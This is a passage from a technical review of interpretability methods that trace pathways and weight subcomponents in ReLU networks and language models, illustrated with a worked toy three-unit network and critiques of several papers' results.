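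Rare paths were also a good sign that an input was unlike the training data. For networks trained on faces, house numbers and CIFAR-10, a detector based on path frequency had an average AUC of 0.97. The best of three other detectors was almost as good on house numbers (0.96) but much worse on CIFAR-10 (0.79). The comparison is slightly biased towards the path-based detector, because one of the seven sets of unfamiliar images appears to come from the same collection that Kroeger and Bindschaedler used to choose the number of clusters. The detector also clusters six summary statistics of each layer's activations, such as their mean and maximum, rather than the full activations used in the other experiments. Its success therefore doesn't validate the paths in those experiments.

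### Prediction and intervention

A cluster may help predict what a network does with a new input without corresponding to any part of the network. For example, REALM predicts unseen data well, but its clusters come from a different network, and approximate versions of them work just as well. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe their method as revealing correlations, not causes. Testing whether a cluster corresponds to a working subnetwork requires changing the network and checking whether the effects match those predicted from the cluster.

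In the student project *Subnetworks and Superposition*, Anand, Foster and Pandiarajan studied single filters in the image classifier AlexNet that responded to unrelated things, such as dogs and stripes. They clustered the images that activated a filter most, then searched for a small subnetwork that kept the filter's response to one cluster and lost its response to the other. They found such subnetworks with only 3–7% of the weights. However, they had optimised the choice of weights to separate those images, and it sometimes changed the filter's response to other images considerably. The result shows that a separating subnetwork exists, but not that the full network uses it.

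Göring and colleagues claim that activation patterns as a whole play a causal role, which is a stronger position than treating gates as a convenient tool for analysis. But they negated units chosen at random, so their experiments don't show whether the units in a particular cluster belong together.

Clusters of units are easier to test, because each one is a definite set of units to remove. Removing a contextual pathway, for example, should affect only the contexts in which it is on. Jarvis and colleagues built a new network from their clusters, which is a demanding test of the whole set. Deleting each cluster from the original network would also show whether the individual clusters are right.

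Since a cluster of inputs doesn't specify any units to delete, one could test it by imposing its most common activation pattern on all its members. If they share a subnetwork, their outputs should hardly change. Suppose that a cluster in the three-unit network contains the inputs (1, 4) and (1, 2), and that its typical pattern has all three units on. Imposing this pattern at (1, 2) changes the output from 2 to 3, because the second unit now passes on its pre-activation of −1 instead of zero. The error is as large as that pre-activation, so it would be small for an input close to the boundary and large for one far from it, although the Hamming distance is 1 in both cases. As a control, one could flip the same number of randomly chosen gates. If that changed the outputs no more than the cluster's pattern did, the network would be tolerant of wrong gates in general, and the test would not be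 evidence of a shared subnetwork.

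## Selecting the pathway behind one prediction

Clustering is used to find subnetworks that many inputs share. Even for a single photograph, an image classifier's active subnetwork is too large to interpret, and many of its units may have little effect on the output. To explain a single prediction, several methods therefore try to select the active units that most affect it.

### Pruning until only the output is left

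Wang and colleagues proposed an early method in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018). They give every unit a multiplier, λ, which scales its activation and cannot be negative. The network's weights stay fixed. For one image, the method adjusts the multipliers to minimise

(difference between the old and new outputs) + γ · Σ λ.

The first term preserves the prediction, and the second pushes the multipliers towards zero. The constant γ sets the balance between them. The units that keep a substantial multiplier form the critical routing path. In VGG-16, Wang and colleagues could remove about 87% of the units without changing the prediction. The paths differed between classes, and between ordinary images and images altered to fool the network.

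In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) object that a pathway can preserve an output without having produced it. Removing a unit changes the pre-activations of later units, so a unit that was off can switch on and replace the removed unit's contribution.

Pruning can select a path that was inactive on the original input, as in this made-up network with four units. Suppose the first-layer units p and q both output 2. In the second layer, u has pre-activation q, v has pre-activation p − 2q, and the network outputs ReLU(u) + ReLU(v). On this input, u is 2 and v is −2, so the output is 2 and all of it comes through q and u. If we delete q, u drops to 0 but v rises to 2, so the output is still 2. A pruning method could therefore report the path from p through v, although v was off and p had no effect on the original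 output.

To show that this can happen in a real network, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad pruning algorithm. It estimates the effect of removing each unit as

|a · ∂f/∂a|,

where a is the unit's activation and f the output. It then removes the unit with the lowest score above zero, recalculates the scores and repeats. Inactive units score exactly zero, so the algorithm never removes them, and some switch on as their neighbours disappear. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When 10% of the units were left, about 69% of those had been off on the original image.

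That figure shows what is possible under the pruning objective, not what ordinary pruning produces. When every multiplier started at 1, as in the original work, only about 8% of the units selected by Wang and colleagues' method had originally been off. With random starting values, the pathways differed more from the original active units. Khakzar and colleagues think the starting value explains why the earlier study found meaningful paths.

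### Scoring units by their contribution

Their alternative is to score every unit once, on the intact network, and keep the highest-scoring units. One version uses the estimate above as the score. In the three-unit network at (1, 4), the top unit scores 4, h₁ scores 3 and h₂ scores 1. Removing any one of these units would change the output by exactly its score, because no other gate would switch. If we keep two units, we keep h₁ and the top unit.

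The other version uses integrated gradients. It scales a layer's activations up from zero to their actual values, averages each unit's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the unit's activation. This approximates the Shapley value, which is the average effect of adding a unit to every possible combination of the other units in its layer. The number of runs needed to calculate the Shapley value exactly doubles with each extra unit, whereas the approximation used 50 runs.

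Both scores are zero for an inactive unit, so neither version can select one. Khakzar and colleagues justify this by treating a zero activation as the absence of a feature, but that absence can be the reason for a prediction. At (4, 5) the three-unit network outputs −1 because h₂ is large enough to switch the top unit off. The closed top gate makes the gradient zero, so the first version gives every unit a score of zero, although removing h₂ would raise the output to 2. Integrated gradients do better, giving 2.5 to h₂ and −0.5 to h₁ when the negative class is the response to explain. They still give zero to the top unit, whose closed gate fixes the output at −1.

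As a visual check, Khakzar and colleagues generated images that maximised a class score using only the selected pathway. For a photograph of figs, pathways with 2% of the units produced recognisable figs when contribution scores were used to select them. Pathways selected by pruning mostly produced images that resembled noise, except when Wang and colleagues' multipliers started at 1.

### What local linearity adds

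Khakzar and colleagues also prove that their selected pathways are locally linear. Their proof uses a modified network in which every unit outside the pathway is fixed at its activation on the original input. Each unit in the pathway has a positive pre-activation, z. The unit stays active as long as the input moves by less than z divided by the length of z's gradient with respect to the input. The smallest of these distances is positive, and the modified network is linear within that distance of the original input.

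The original network is also linear around almost every input, since a pre-activation is seldom exactly zero. Freezing some units can enlarge the linear region. At (1, 4) in the three-unit network, the nearest boundary is that of h₂, 0.71 away. If we select h₁ and the top unit and freeze h₂ at 1, the nearest boundary is 2.12 away.

The drawback of the larger region is that the modified network computes −x₁ + x₂ there, while the real one computes −2x₁ + 5. Both give 3 at (1, 4), but at (1, 5) the modified network gives 4 and the real one still gives 3. The agreement at (1, 4) is not evidence for the selection, because freezing units at their original activations reproduces the original output for any selection of units, including an empty one.

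The gradient of the modified network, which Khakzar and colleagues call the pathway gradient, assigns a value to each pixel. They tested these values in two ways. In one test, they removed pixels starting with the least important and measured how much the output changed. In the other, they removed the most important pixels, retrained a network on the damaged images and measured its accuracy, which should fall if the pixels mattered. The table gives the areas under the resulting curves, and lower is better throughout. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs, and GradCAM is a standard method that weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.

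| Source of the pixel values | Least important first, ImageNet | Retraining, CIFAR-10 | Retraining, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| GradCAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient (integrated gradients on units) | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |

Scoring units instead of pixels clearly helped. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that a unit responds to a group of related pixels, so its score takes their correlation into account. They conclude that the results validate the pathways as well as the pixel values. That conclusion seems too strong, because their tests removed pixels from the original network's input and never ran the pathway alone. GradCAM also did about as well without selecting a pathway. Repeating the tests with randomly selected active units would show how much the selection contributed.

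### Building a path backwards from the output

Lim and colleagues select units in relation to a target class. Their algorithm builds a path, or connected set of hidden units, one layer at a time, starting from the last hidden layer:

1. For each unit, calculate how much it adds to the score of every class.
2. Convert these contributions into importances with the softmax function. The importance for the target class is e raised to the unit's contribution to that class, divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes.
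3. Keep the units with the highest importance, up to a maximum number called the width, if their importance exceeds 1 divided by the number of classes.
4. Move down one layer and repeat, counting only effects that pass through the units already kept. Stop after a chosen number of layers, called the depth.

If the path stops before the first layer, the method uses all active units in the layers below that point. An inactive unit adds nothing to any class, so its importance equals the threshold and the algorithm rejects it. The same happens to a unit that supports all classes equally.

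Lim and colleagues run the algorithm on the three-unit network at (1, 4), with a depth of 2 and a width of 1. There are two classes, and a unit that adds some amount to the positive class takes the same amount from the negative one. The top unit adds 4, so its importance should be

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.9997.

The printed value is 0.982. For h₁, which adds 3, the formula gives 0.998, but the printed value is 0.953. For h₂, which adds −1, the formula gives 0.119, but the printed value is 0.269. Setting the negative class's score to 0 produces the printed values. The error does not affect the result here, because h₁ and the top unit are above the threshold of 0.5 either way and h₂ is below it.

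The selected path through h₁ and the top unit contributes −x₁ + x₂, which equals 3 for this input. Adding the remaining biases of 1 gives 4, but the network's output is 3. The difference of −1 is the contribution of h₂, which the algorithm dropped because it counted against the positive class.

The choice also changes the apparent effect of x₂. On the selected path, raising x₂ raises the output, but in the real network a small change in x₂ at (1, 4) has no effect. The path is more informative about a larger change, such as a move to (1, 2). It correctly predicts an output of 2 there, because h₂ is off and the path with its biases is the whole active subnetwork.

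The algorithm can also return no path. At (2.7, 4), all three units are on, as at (1, 4), but the output is −0.4, so the predicted class is negative. The top unit adds 0.6 to the positive class, so it fails the threshold for the negative class and no path remains. The prediction is negative because of the output's bias of −1, which is not part of any unit's contribution.

For images, Lim and colleagues multiplied each pixel by its coefficient in the selected path's linear map. They tested this on two standard classifiers with a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and on a small network with CIFAR-10. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank image in order of importance (higher scores are better), and the deletion test removes them from the original image in the same order (lower scores are better). One comparison method, input times gradient, does the same calculation with all the active units,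 so comparing the two shows the effect of selecting a path.

| Network | Insertion, all active units | Insertion, selected path | Deletion, all active units | Deletion, selected path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.883 | 0.936 | 0.215 | 0.179 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.180 | 0.179 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.742 | 0.833 | 0.142 | 0.239 |

The selected paths had the best insertion scores of the seven methods on all three networks. They never had the best deletion score, and on CIFAR-10 they ranked fifth for deletion. This is roughly as expected, because the algorithm keeps only units that favour the target class, and insertion measures whether the chosen pixels are enough to support that class.

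The method can also split an explanation by starting a separate path from each selected unit in the last hidden layer. For a photograph of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another an ear. When the network mistook a mantis for a prison, the path for "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars. Both explanations are plausible, but confirming the second would require changing the background and checking whether the prediction changed.

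### Softening the gates after the prediction

Satkiewicz's excitation pullbacks are explanations that use smooth gates. They keep all the units but reduce the influence of those near their thresholds. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025), a later version of the same paper, calls them soft pullbacks.

The network makes its prediction with the usual hard gates. The method then works backwards from the chosen class score to the input, as one does to compute a gradient, but replaces each gate with

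Φ(z/τ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and τ sets how gradual the rise is. Satkiewicz and colleagues used τ = 0.6 for ReLUs. If random changes to the input gave a unit's pre-activation a normal distribution around z with standard deviation τ, Φ(z/τ) would be the probability that its gate was open. The soft pullback then approximates an average of the gradients at nearby inputs, if the units vary independently. It takes only one backward pass, whereas averaging gradients the usual way takes many.

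In the three-unit network, h₂ switches on as x₂ passes 3 with x₁ fixed at 1. The table shows the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ on either side.

| Input | h₂ | Hard gate | Soft gate | Gradient | Soft pullback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2.9) | −0.1 | 0 | 0.43 | (−1, 1) | (−1.43, 0.57) |
| (1, 3.1) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.57 | (−2, 0) | (−1.57, 0.43) |

The gradient jumps, while the soft pullback hardly changes. But at (1, 2.9) the soft pullback gives substantial weight to a unit that is off, which Khakzar and colleagues wanted to avoid. This is less arbitrary than in pruning, because only inactive units close to their thresholds receive much weight. Replacing a hard gate with a soft one changes a single unit's output by at most about 0.17τ, or 0.10 here. In a deep network, these errors can accumulate across layers.

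Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, VGG-11 and a vision transformer. They replaced gradients with pullbacks in four explanation procedures and compared the results on five measures, for a total of 60 comparisons. Pullbacks were better in 46 and worse in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. For the two ReLU networks alone, pullbacks were better in 33 of 40 comparisons.

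The largest improvement was in infidelity, which measures the error in using an explanation to predict how the output changes when the input changes. On ResNet-50, the soft pullback reduced infidelity from the plain gradient's 83.3 to 6.0 and raised a measure of correlation between predicted and actual changes from 0.24 to 0.39. When the procedure already averaged over noisy inputs, pullbacks reduced infidelity from 66.9 to 8.1, but the correlation measure was 0.33 with or without them.

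Satkiewicz and colleagues also changed photographs by taking a few steps in the direction of the pullback for a chosen class. With "ostrich" as the target, ten steps added necks, beaks and eyes to photographs without ostriches. Steps along the ordinary gradient mostly added what looked like noise. Clear pictures are not always good evidence of what a network has learned. Guided backpropagation, which also alters the backward pass, produces clear pictures that barely change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. The pullback pictures do depend on the chosen class, which counts in their favour. But after several steps, the explanations for different classes resembled each other more than the gradient-based ones did, with a similarity of 0.21 against 0.002 on ResNet-50. The researchers attribute this resemblance to features that the classes share.

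Satkiewicz supports the method theoretically with the path stability hypothesis, which proposes that activation patterns largely settle during training and that the final network's pre-activations reflect which paths were consistently active. A strongly positive pre-activation would then mean that the gate had long been open for similar inputs. If so, the soft pullback would approximate the gradient of a simpler model with fixed path features, and that model would account for most of the network's decision.

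The image results are compatible with this hypothesis but don't test it, because averaging away abrupt changes should make explanations steadier whether or not the gates settled early. Lakshminarayanan and Singh provide more direct but mixed evidence, using gates taken from different stages of training. Early gates already supported most of the final accuracy, but later ones did better, so useful changes continued well into training. One could test the hypothesis directly by recording which gates flip during training and whether their pre-activations are still near zero at the end.

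### Keeping every active unit

*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) presents ReLU Region Reasoning, a method that computes the exact affine map for the input's activation region instead of selecting a pathway. Multiplying each coefficient by its input gives that feature's contribution to a class score. The derivative of the softmax then converts this into an approximate contribution to the class probability.

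The map reproduces the output exactly, but it may apply to very few inputs. Barua and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 units on several datasets. On Spambase, a collection of about 4,600 emails, the training emails fell into 1,981 regions. The test emails fell into 507, of which 235 contained no training email. Simpler networks had larger regions. In a network with a single layer of eight units, one region contained two thirds of the test cases from a large health survey. Networks that took MNIST images directly as input had between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one per image.

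Barua and colleagues estimate how far an input can change before the map stops being valid. They divide each pre-activation by the length of the unit's weight vector and take the smallest result. For the three-layer network on the Iris dataset of flower measurements, the median was 0.109 in standardised units. The calculation is correct for first-layer units, but for later units it measures distance in the previous layer's activations rather than in the input.

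The error can make an unsafe change look safe. At (2.7, 4) in the three-unit network, the top unit has a pre-activation of 0.6 and weights of 1 and −1, so the formula gives a distance of 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. But within the region, the unit's pre-activation is −2x₁ + 6, so the true distance is 0.6/2 = 0.3. Raising x₁ by 0.35 therefore switches the unit off, even though 0.35 is less than the formula's 0.42. Dividing instead by the length of the pre-activation's gradient with respect to the input, as Khakzar and colleagues do, gives the correct distance.

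### Does the explanation predict the output?

One way to compare the methods is to compute each one's explanation at (1, 4) and use it to predict the output at other inputs. Here the contribution-based pathway and the backward path both consist of h₁ and the top unit, but the first keeps h₂ as a constant and the second drops it. In the table, the soft pullback weights the biases by the same soft gates as the inputs.

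| Explanation computed at (1, 4) | At (1, 4) | At (1, 2) | At (2.7, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's actual output | 3 | 2 | −0.4 |
| All active units | 3 | 3 | −0.4 |
| Contribution-based pathway, h₂ frozen | 3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Backward path with biases | 4 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Soft pullback with biases | 3.05 | 2.95 | −0.27 |

Using all active units gives the exact output at (2.7, 4), which lies in the same region, but the wrong output at (1, 2), which lies outside it. The backward path is wrong at (2.7, 4) and exact at (1, 2). Both two-unit explanations predict the wrong class at (2.7, 4) because they leave out the unit that lowers the output there. A pathway that supports a prediction can therefore be a poor guide to when the prediction will change.

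A more direct test of a selected pathway is to delete all the other units and run the network again. Deleting h₂ at (1, 4) raises the output from 3 to 4 but leaves the class unchanged, so the remaining pathway passes if the aim is to preserve only the class and fails if the aim is to preserve the output. Wang and colleagues' objective includes this test, but it also allows units that were inactive in the full network to turn on and replace deleted ones. Holding every gate at its original value during pruning would prevent this. In the four-unit example, v would then stay off, deleting q would reduce the output to zero, and the method would have to keep q and u. The pathway would still depend on the deleted units to set the gates, so it would explain how the open gates produced the output, but not why they were open.

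### Do similar inputs get similar pathways?

Barua and colleagues report that their method ranked features identically in 50 stability test runs, which used the same input but different random seeds. On Spambase, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.09 for LIME and 0.51 for SHAP, two widely used methods that rely on random sampling. A method without random steps always gives the same answer for the same input, so the test doesn't show whether a slightly different email would get a similar explanation.

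Satkiewicz and colleagues measured how much an explanation changes when the image changes slightly. On ResNet-50, the largest change was 0.95 for the gradient and 0.12 for the soft pullback. On the transformer, the two were about equal (1.03 and 1.07). Steadiness is useful only alongside accuracy, since an explanation that ignored the input would be perfectly steady. On ResNet-50, the soft pullback was both steadier and more accurate than the gradient.

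Lim and colleagues looked for similar paths among images of the same class. They counted how often the algorithm selected each unit for images of bell peppers, huskies and red foxes. In the late layers they plot, it selected some units for nearly every image of a class and others almost never. The frequently selected units differed even between huskies and foxes. They conclude that each class has its own common path.

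This consistency comes partly from the scoring method. In the last hidden layer, a unit's importance depends on its activation and its weights to the class scores, and those weights are the same for every image. A unit with a large weight to "husky" therefore tends to pass the threshold whenever it is active and "husky" is the target. One control would be to compute the path to "husky" on photographs of bell peppers. If the algorithm selected mostly the same units as it does for photographs of huskies, the common path would reflect the target class more than anything the husky photographs share.

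## Subnetworks defined by weights instead of units

Selecting whole units works best when each unit does one job. If a unit does several, its gate shows that the unit is on but not which job it is doing. In the three-unit network, h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 4 has a pre-activation of 1 at both (5, 0) and (0, 5), so its gate is the same even though x₁ turns the unit on at the first input and x₂ at the second.

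In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) study a toy network with 100 inputs, 50 ReLU units and 100 outputs, where each output should be xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The network has too few units to give each function its own. After training, it spreads each function over several units, so the units have mixed selectivity, and a list of active units is a poor guide to which functions are in use.

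Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead. It writes the vector of all the network's weights, θ, as a sum of parameter components, only a few of which should matter on any one input:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

In the three-unit network, for example, we can split the first layer's weight matrix by columns, so that one component contains both weights on x₁ and the other both weights on x₂. The network doesn't need the x₁ component at (0, 5), where x₁ is zero, or the x₂ component at (5, 0), where x₂ is zero. At (1, 4) it needs both, because deleting the x₁ component raises the output from 3 to 5 and deleting the x₂ component lowers it to 1.

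### Choosing components by attribution

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Let D(θ′) be the difference between the network's output with weights θ′ and its original output, for the same input. APD minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

- ‖θ − Σ P_c‖², so that the components add up to the original weights.
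- D(sum of the top k components), so that k components are enough to reproduce the output.
- Σ |λ|ᵖ, summed over the singular values λ of the components' weight matrices, so that each component has a low rank.

To choose the top k, APD estimates each component's effect by multiplying its weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. This estimate can be badly wrong. For example, at the input (1, 4), the weight from x₂ to h₁ has a gradient of 4 and the weight from x₂ to h₂ has a gradient of −4. Both weights are 1, so the x₂ component gets an attribution of 4 − 4 = 0, even though deleting it lowers the output by 2.

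Bushnaq and colleagues list two further problems with APD. The researcher has to guess k, and the results are sensitive to it. Each component is also as large as the whole network, so 1,000 components need 1,000 times the memory.

In April 2025, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), which also looks for directions in the space of weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that L3D reconstructs gradients instead of the weights themselves. If E(x) measures how far the output for x is from a reference output, the objective is roughly

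‖∇E(x) − Σ aₖ(x) · vₖ‖²,

where the vₖ are the learned directions and only a few of the coefficients aₖ(x) may be non-zero for each input. The directions describe which small changes to the weights would affect similar inputs. They need not add up to the network's weights, and a gradient can miss the effect of a large change, as it does for the x₂ component at (1, 4).

### Causal importance and random ablation

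Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, replaces attributions with ablation, which means removing or weakening a component and checking the output. It splits each weight matrix separately into subcomponents of rank one:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

A subcomponent responds to the input along one direction, v_c, and adds to the output along another, u_c. In a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, specifying a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for more computations than units.

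A small trained network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance, g_c, a number from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) · r_c,

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. With W′ for the masked weights, the objective is

‖W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ‖² + β₁ · D(W′) + β₂ · D(W′, one layer at a time) + β₃ · Σ |g_c|ᵖ.

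The last term lowers every importance, and the two middle terms stop it from falling where ablation would change the output.

The three-unit network gives an example of an intermediate value. At (1, 4), suppose we leave the x₁ component intact and multiply the x₂ component by m. The output stays at 3 as m falls from 1 to 0.75, because the effects through h₁ and h₂ cancel. Below 0.75, the gate of h₂ is closed and the output falls. The lowest importance that preserves the output is therefore 0.75 for the x₂ component. For the x₁ component it is 1, since any weakening changes the output.

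The network computes a gate itself, from one unit's pre-activation. Another network has to estimate causal importance, which depends on everything between the component and the output, on how the researcher has divided up the other weights, and on how much error is acceptable. Causal importance can also identify the weights that keep a gate closed. At (4, 5), the closed top gate makes the gradients for all first-layer weights zero, but deleting the x₁ component opens that gate and raises the output from −1 to 5.

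### Toy networks with known answers

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on the network with 100 functions and 50 units. SPD divided the input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, each connected to many units. When a single input was non-zero, only the matching subcomponent had high importance. Each subcomponent's weights also closely matched how the original network used its units for that function.

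SPD split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents that were nearly always important together, so Bushnaq and colleagues treat them as a single component of rank 50. APD had split the same matrix into about 100 parts, one per function. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that APD's answer came from a poor choice of k. But they did not know the correct answer for this matrix in advance, so only the input matrix tests SPD against a known answer.

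The expected components are clearer in a simpler network that compresses five inputs into two dimensions and reconstructs them with x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each column of W handles one input, and most inputs are zero at any time, so the five columns should be the components. With 20 subcomponents available, SPD used five and left the rest close to zero. The five pointed in the same directions as the columns (a cosine similarity of 1.000) and averaged 99.3% of the columns' length, compared with about 90% for APD. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a two-by-two identity matrix in the middle of the network, SPD found two more subcomponents, as expected, while APD failed.

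These results depend on β₃. In the network with 100 functions, a low value gave several important subcomponents for one input, while a high value split the output matrix into about 100 parts, much as APD had done. Researchers can tell which value is right when they already know the correct decomposition, but in a language model they don't, so they have to judge by other measures.

### Adversarial ablation in a language model

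In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues found that random masks were too lenient. A few combinations of masks could ruin the output, but random sampling seldom hit them. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) therefore also searches for harmful masks by gradient ascent. Its objective is

β₁ · max D(W′) + β₂ · average D(W′) + β₃ · Σ s_c + β₄ · Σ s_c · log₂(1 + s_c) + β₅ · ‖W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ‖².

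The maximum is over the permitted masks, the average is over random ones, and s_c is the sum of |g_c|ᵖ over all the tokens in a batch.

A single rank-one subcomponent can combine two unrelated computations, and the β₄ term discourages this. Suppose a subcomponent is important on 500 of 1,000 tokens, 250 for each computation. Splitting it in two leaves Σ s_c at 500, so the β₃ term does not favor the split. But the split lowers the sum in the β₄ term from about 4,480 to 3,990.

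Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its units use a smooth activation function and have no exact gates, but VPD doesn't need exact gates. About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. The table compares the model's prediction error with different sets of weights. The last column gives the share of the original training computation needed to reach the same error.

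| Weights | Cross-entropy loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23, to 2.94. This increase is small compared with the total improvement from training, since a model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. But the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the increase cancels out the progress it made in the rest.

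A subcomponent can also span several standard units. Transformers move information between tokens through attention, which is divided into parallel heads that researchers often study one at a time. In the second layer, one pair of subcomponents produced attention to recent tokens in several heads. Deleting one member of the pair greatly reduced that attention, while deleting other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect.

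To test editing, Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of one subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons, so that the model completed them as surprised faces. A conventional fine-tuning method produced the same change from 947 examples, with fewer side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked an easy case, so the edit shows that a subcomponent can have a specific and predictable effect, but not how often subcomponents do.

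### Removing components together

Deleting components one at a time can give the wrong idea of which ones matter. The three-unit network has examples of both possible errors:

| Input | Weights removed | Original output | Without one | Without the other | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | h₁ → top, h₂ → top | 1 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| (11, 10) | x₁ → h₂, x₂ → h₂ | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

At (2, 5), the contributions of h₁ and h₂ cancel. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that only tests joint removal could classify both as unimportant, although removing either one alone has a large effect. At (11, 10), h₂ is far above the level needed to switch off the top unit. Either weight alone keeps it above that level, so removing one at a time makes both look unimportant.

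VPD requires the output to stay the same under every combination of full or partial ablations of the unimportant subcomponents. At (2, 5), it would have to count both weights as important. This rule is also meant to make explanations of single inputs compatible, so that if one set of subcomponents explains one input and another set explains a second, the two sets together still give the right output for both.

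Explanations need many more subcomponents under the strict rule. Given "The princess lost", the language model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. When Bushnaq and colleagues required only that the subcomponents selected to explain this prediction be sufficient by themselves, they found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. But a harmful choice of masks for the other subcomponents reduced it to less than 0.0005, even with those six intact. When they searched with adversarial masks, they found 150 subcomponents, and the probability was 0.443 in the worst case they found.

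The six fit a simple explanation in which one group carries the information that a princess is female and another detects that a verb such as "lost" may precede a pronoun. Since they do better than the whole model, they must leave out subcomponents that make other words more likely. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much earlier work on circuits has the same fault, because it looked for parts that were sufficient without testing partial ablations of the rest.

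Removing two subcomponents together can also show whether they depend on each other. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one of two subcomponents reduces this to 0.158, and removing the other reduces it to 0.243. If their effects on the log-odds were additive, removing both would give about 0.048. The measured value was 0.046, so the two contribute almost independently on this prompt. A much higher value would have suggested that their effects overlapped, and a much lower one that each compensated for the loss of the other.

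### Attributing one component's use to another

To trace how subcomponents affect each other, Bushnaq and colleagues calculate

attribution(c′ → c) = (∂a_c/∂a_c′)* · a_c′ · g_c′,

where a_c is the strength with which the input activates subcomponent c. The asterisk means that they block the gradient through all other subcomponents, which leaves only the direct effect of c′ on c. Multiplying by g_c′ removes sources that are not important for the output.

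The result applies to one prompt and, like any gradient, can miss a source that matters. If an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, the gradient is close to zero even when removing the source would change the head's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a graph of such attributions shows where information flows, but not the function by which one component determines another.

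Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use a score that averages over many texts:

interaction(c₁, c₂) = average(g_c₂ · e_c₁) · ⟨u_c₁, v_c₂⟩,

where e_c₁ is the size of c₁'s contribution. A high score means that c₁ contributes when c₂ is in use, and that its output lies along the direction to which c₂ responds. This doesn't establish that c₂ would fall out of use without c₁. They also define a more direct measure, the change in g_c when one removes an earlier feature, but calculating it for every pair of features and components would be too expensive during training.

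They tested some of the links in GPT-2 small, using a circuit that earlier researchers had mapped for choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The score linked components that detect repeated names to components in a later attention head, which helps stop the model from choosing the repeated name. Removing a pair of components from the later head greatly weakened the attention pattern that does this. This confirms what the pair does, but confirming the link would also require removing the earlier components and checking whether the pair was still used.

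### Overlap between tasks

If pathways are reusable, related tasks should share them. Mondorf, Wold and Plank tested this in *Circuit Compositions* (ACL 2025). They trained a transformer on ten string operations, such as copying and reversing, and found a circuit for each. They measured overlap by counting shared nodes, and transfer by running one operation's circuit on another operation and comparing its output with the full model's. Similar operations had circuits with notable overlap and some transfer. Combining the nodes of two circuits could also produce abilities that neither had alone, which is stronger evidence of reuse than overlap is.

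The adversarial search of Bushnaq and colleagues found 160 subcomponents for "The prince lost" and 150 for "The princess lost", with 95 appearing at the same positions in both. The overlap is 63% if measured against the smaller set, but 44% if measured against the two sets combined.

The method used to find the circuits matters even more. The less strict search gave six subcomponents for each prompt, and the two sets have none in common. These small circuits alone would suggest that the model uses separate mechanisms for the two prompts, while the larger circuits suggest that it mostly uses the same one.

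Testing whether subcomponents transfer to other prompts provides information that measuring their overlap can't. The six subcomponents for "princess" also predict "her" after "The lady lost", so they are not specific to one word. The six for "prince" predict "his" even after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

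### How many components, and do runs agree?

Many methods that split a model's activations into features find more features whenever given room for more. But when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents available to VPD from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count uses a different threshold from the earlier figure of 10,000.) The masks kept the number stable. If VPD divided one mechanism into many specialised copies, it would have to count most of them as unimportant on each input, and switching them on would then spoil the output.

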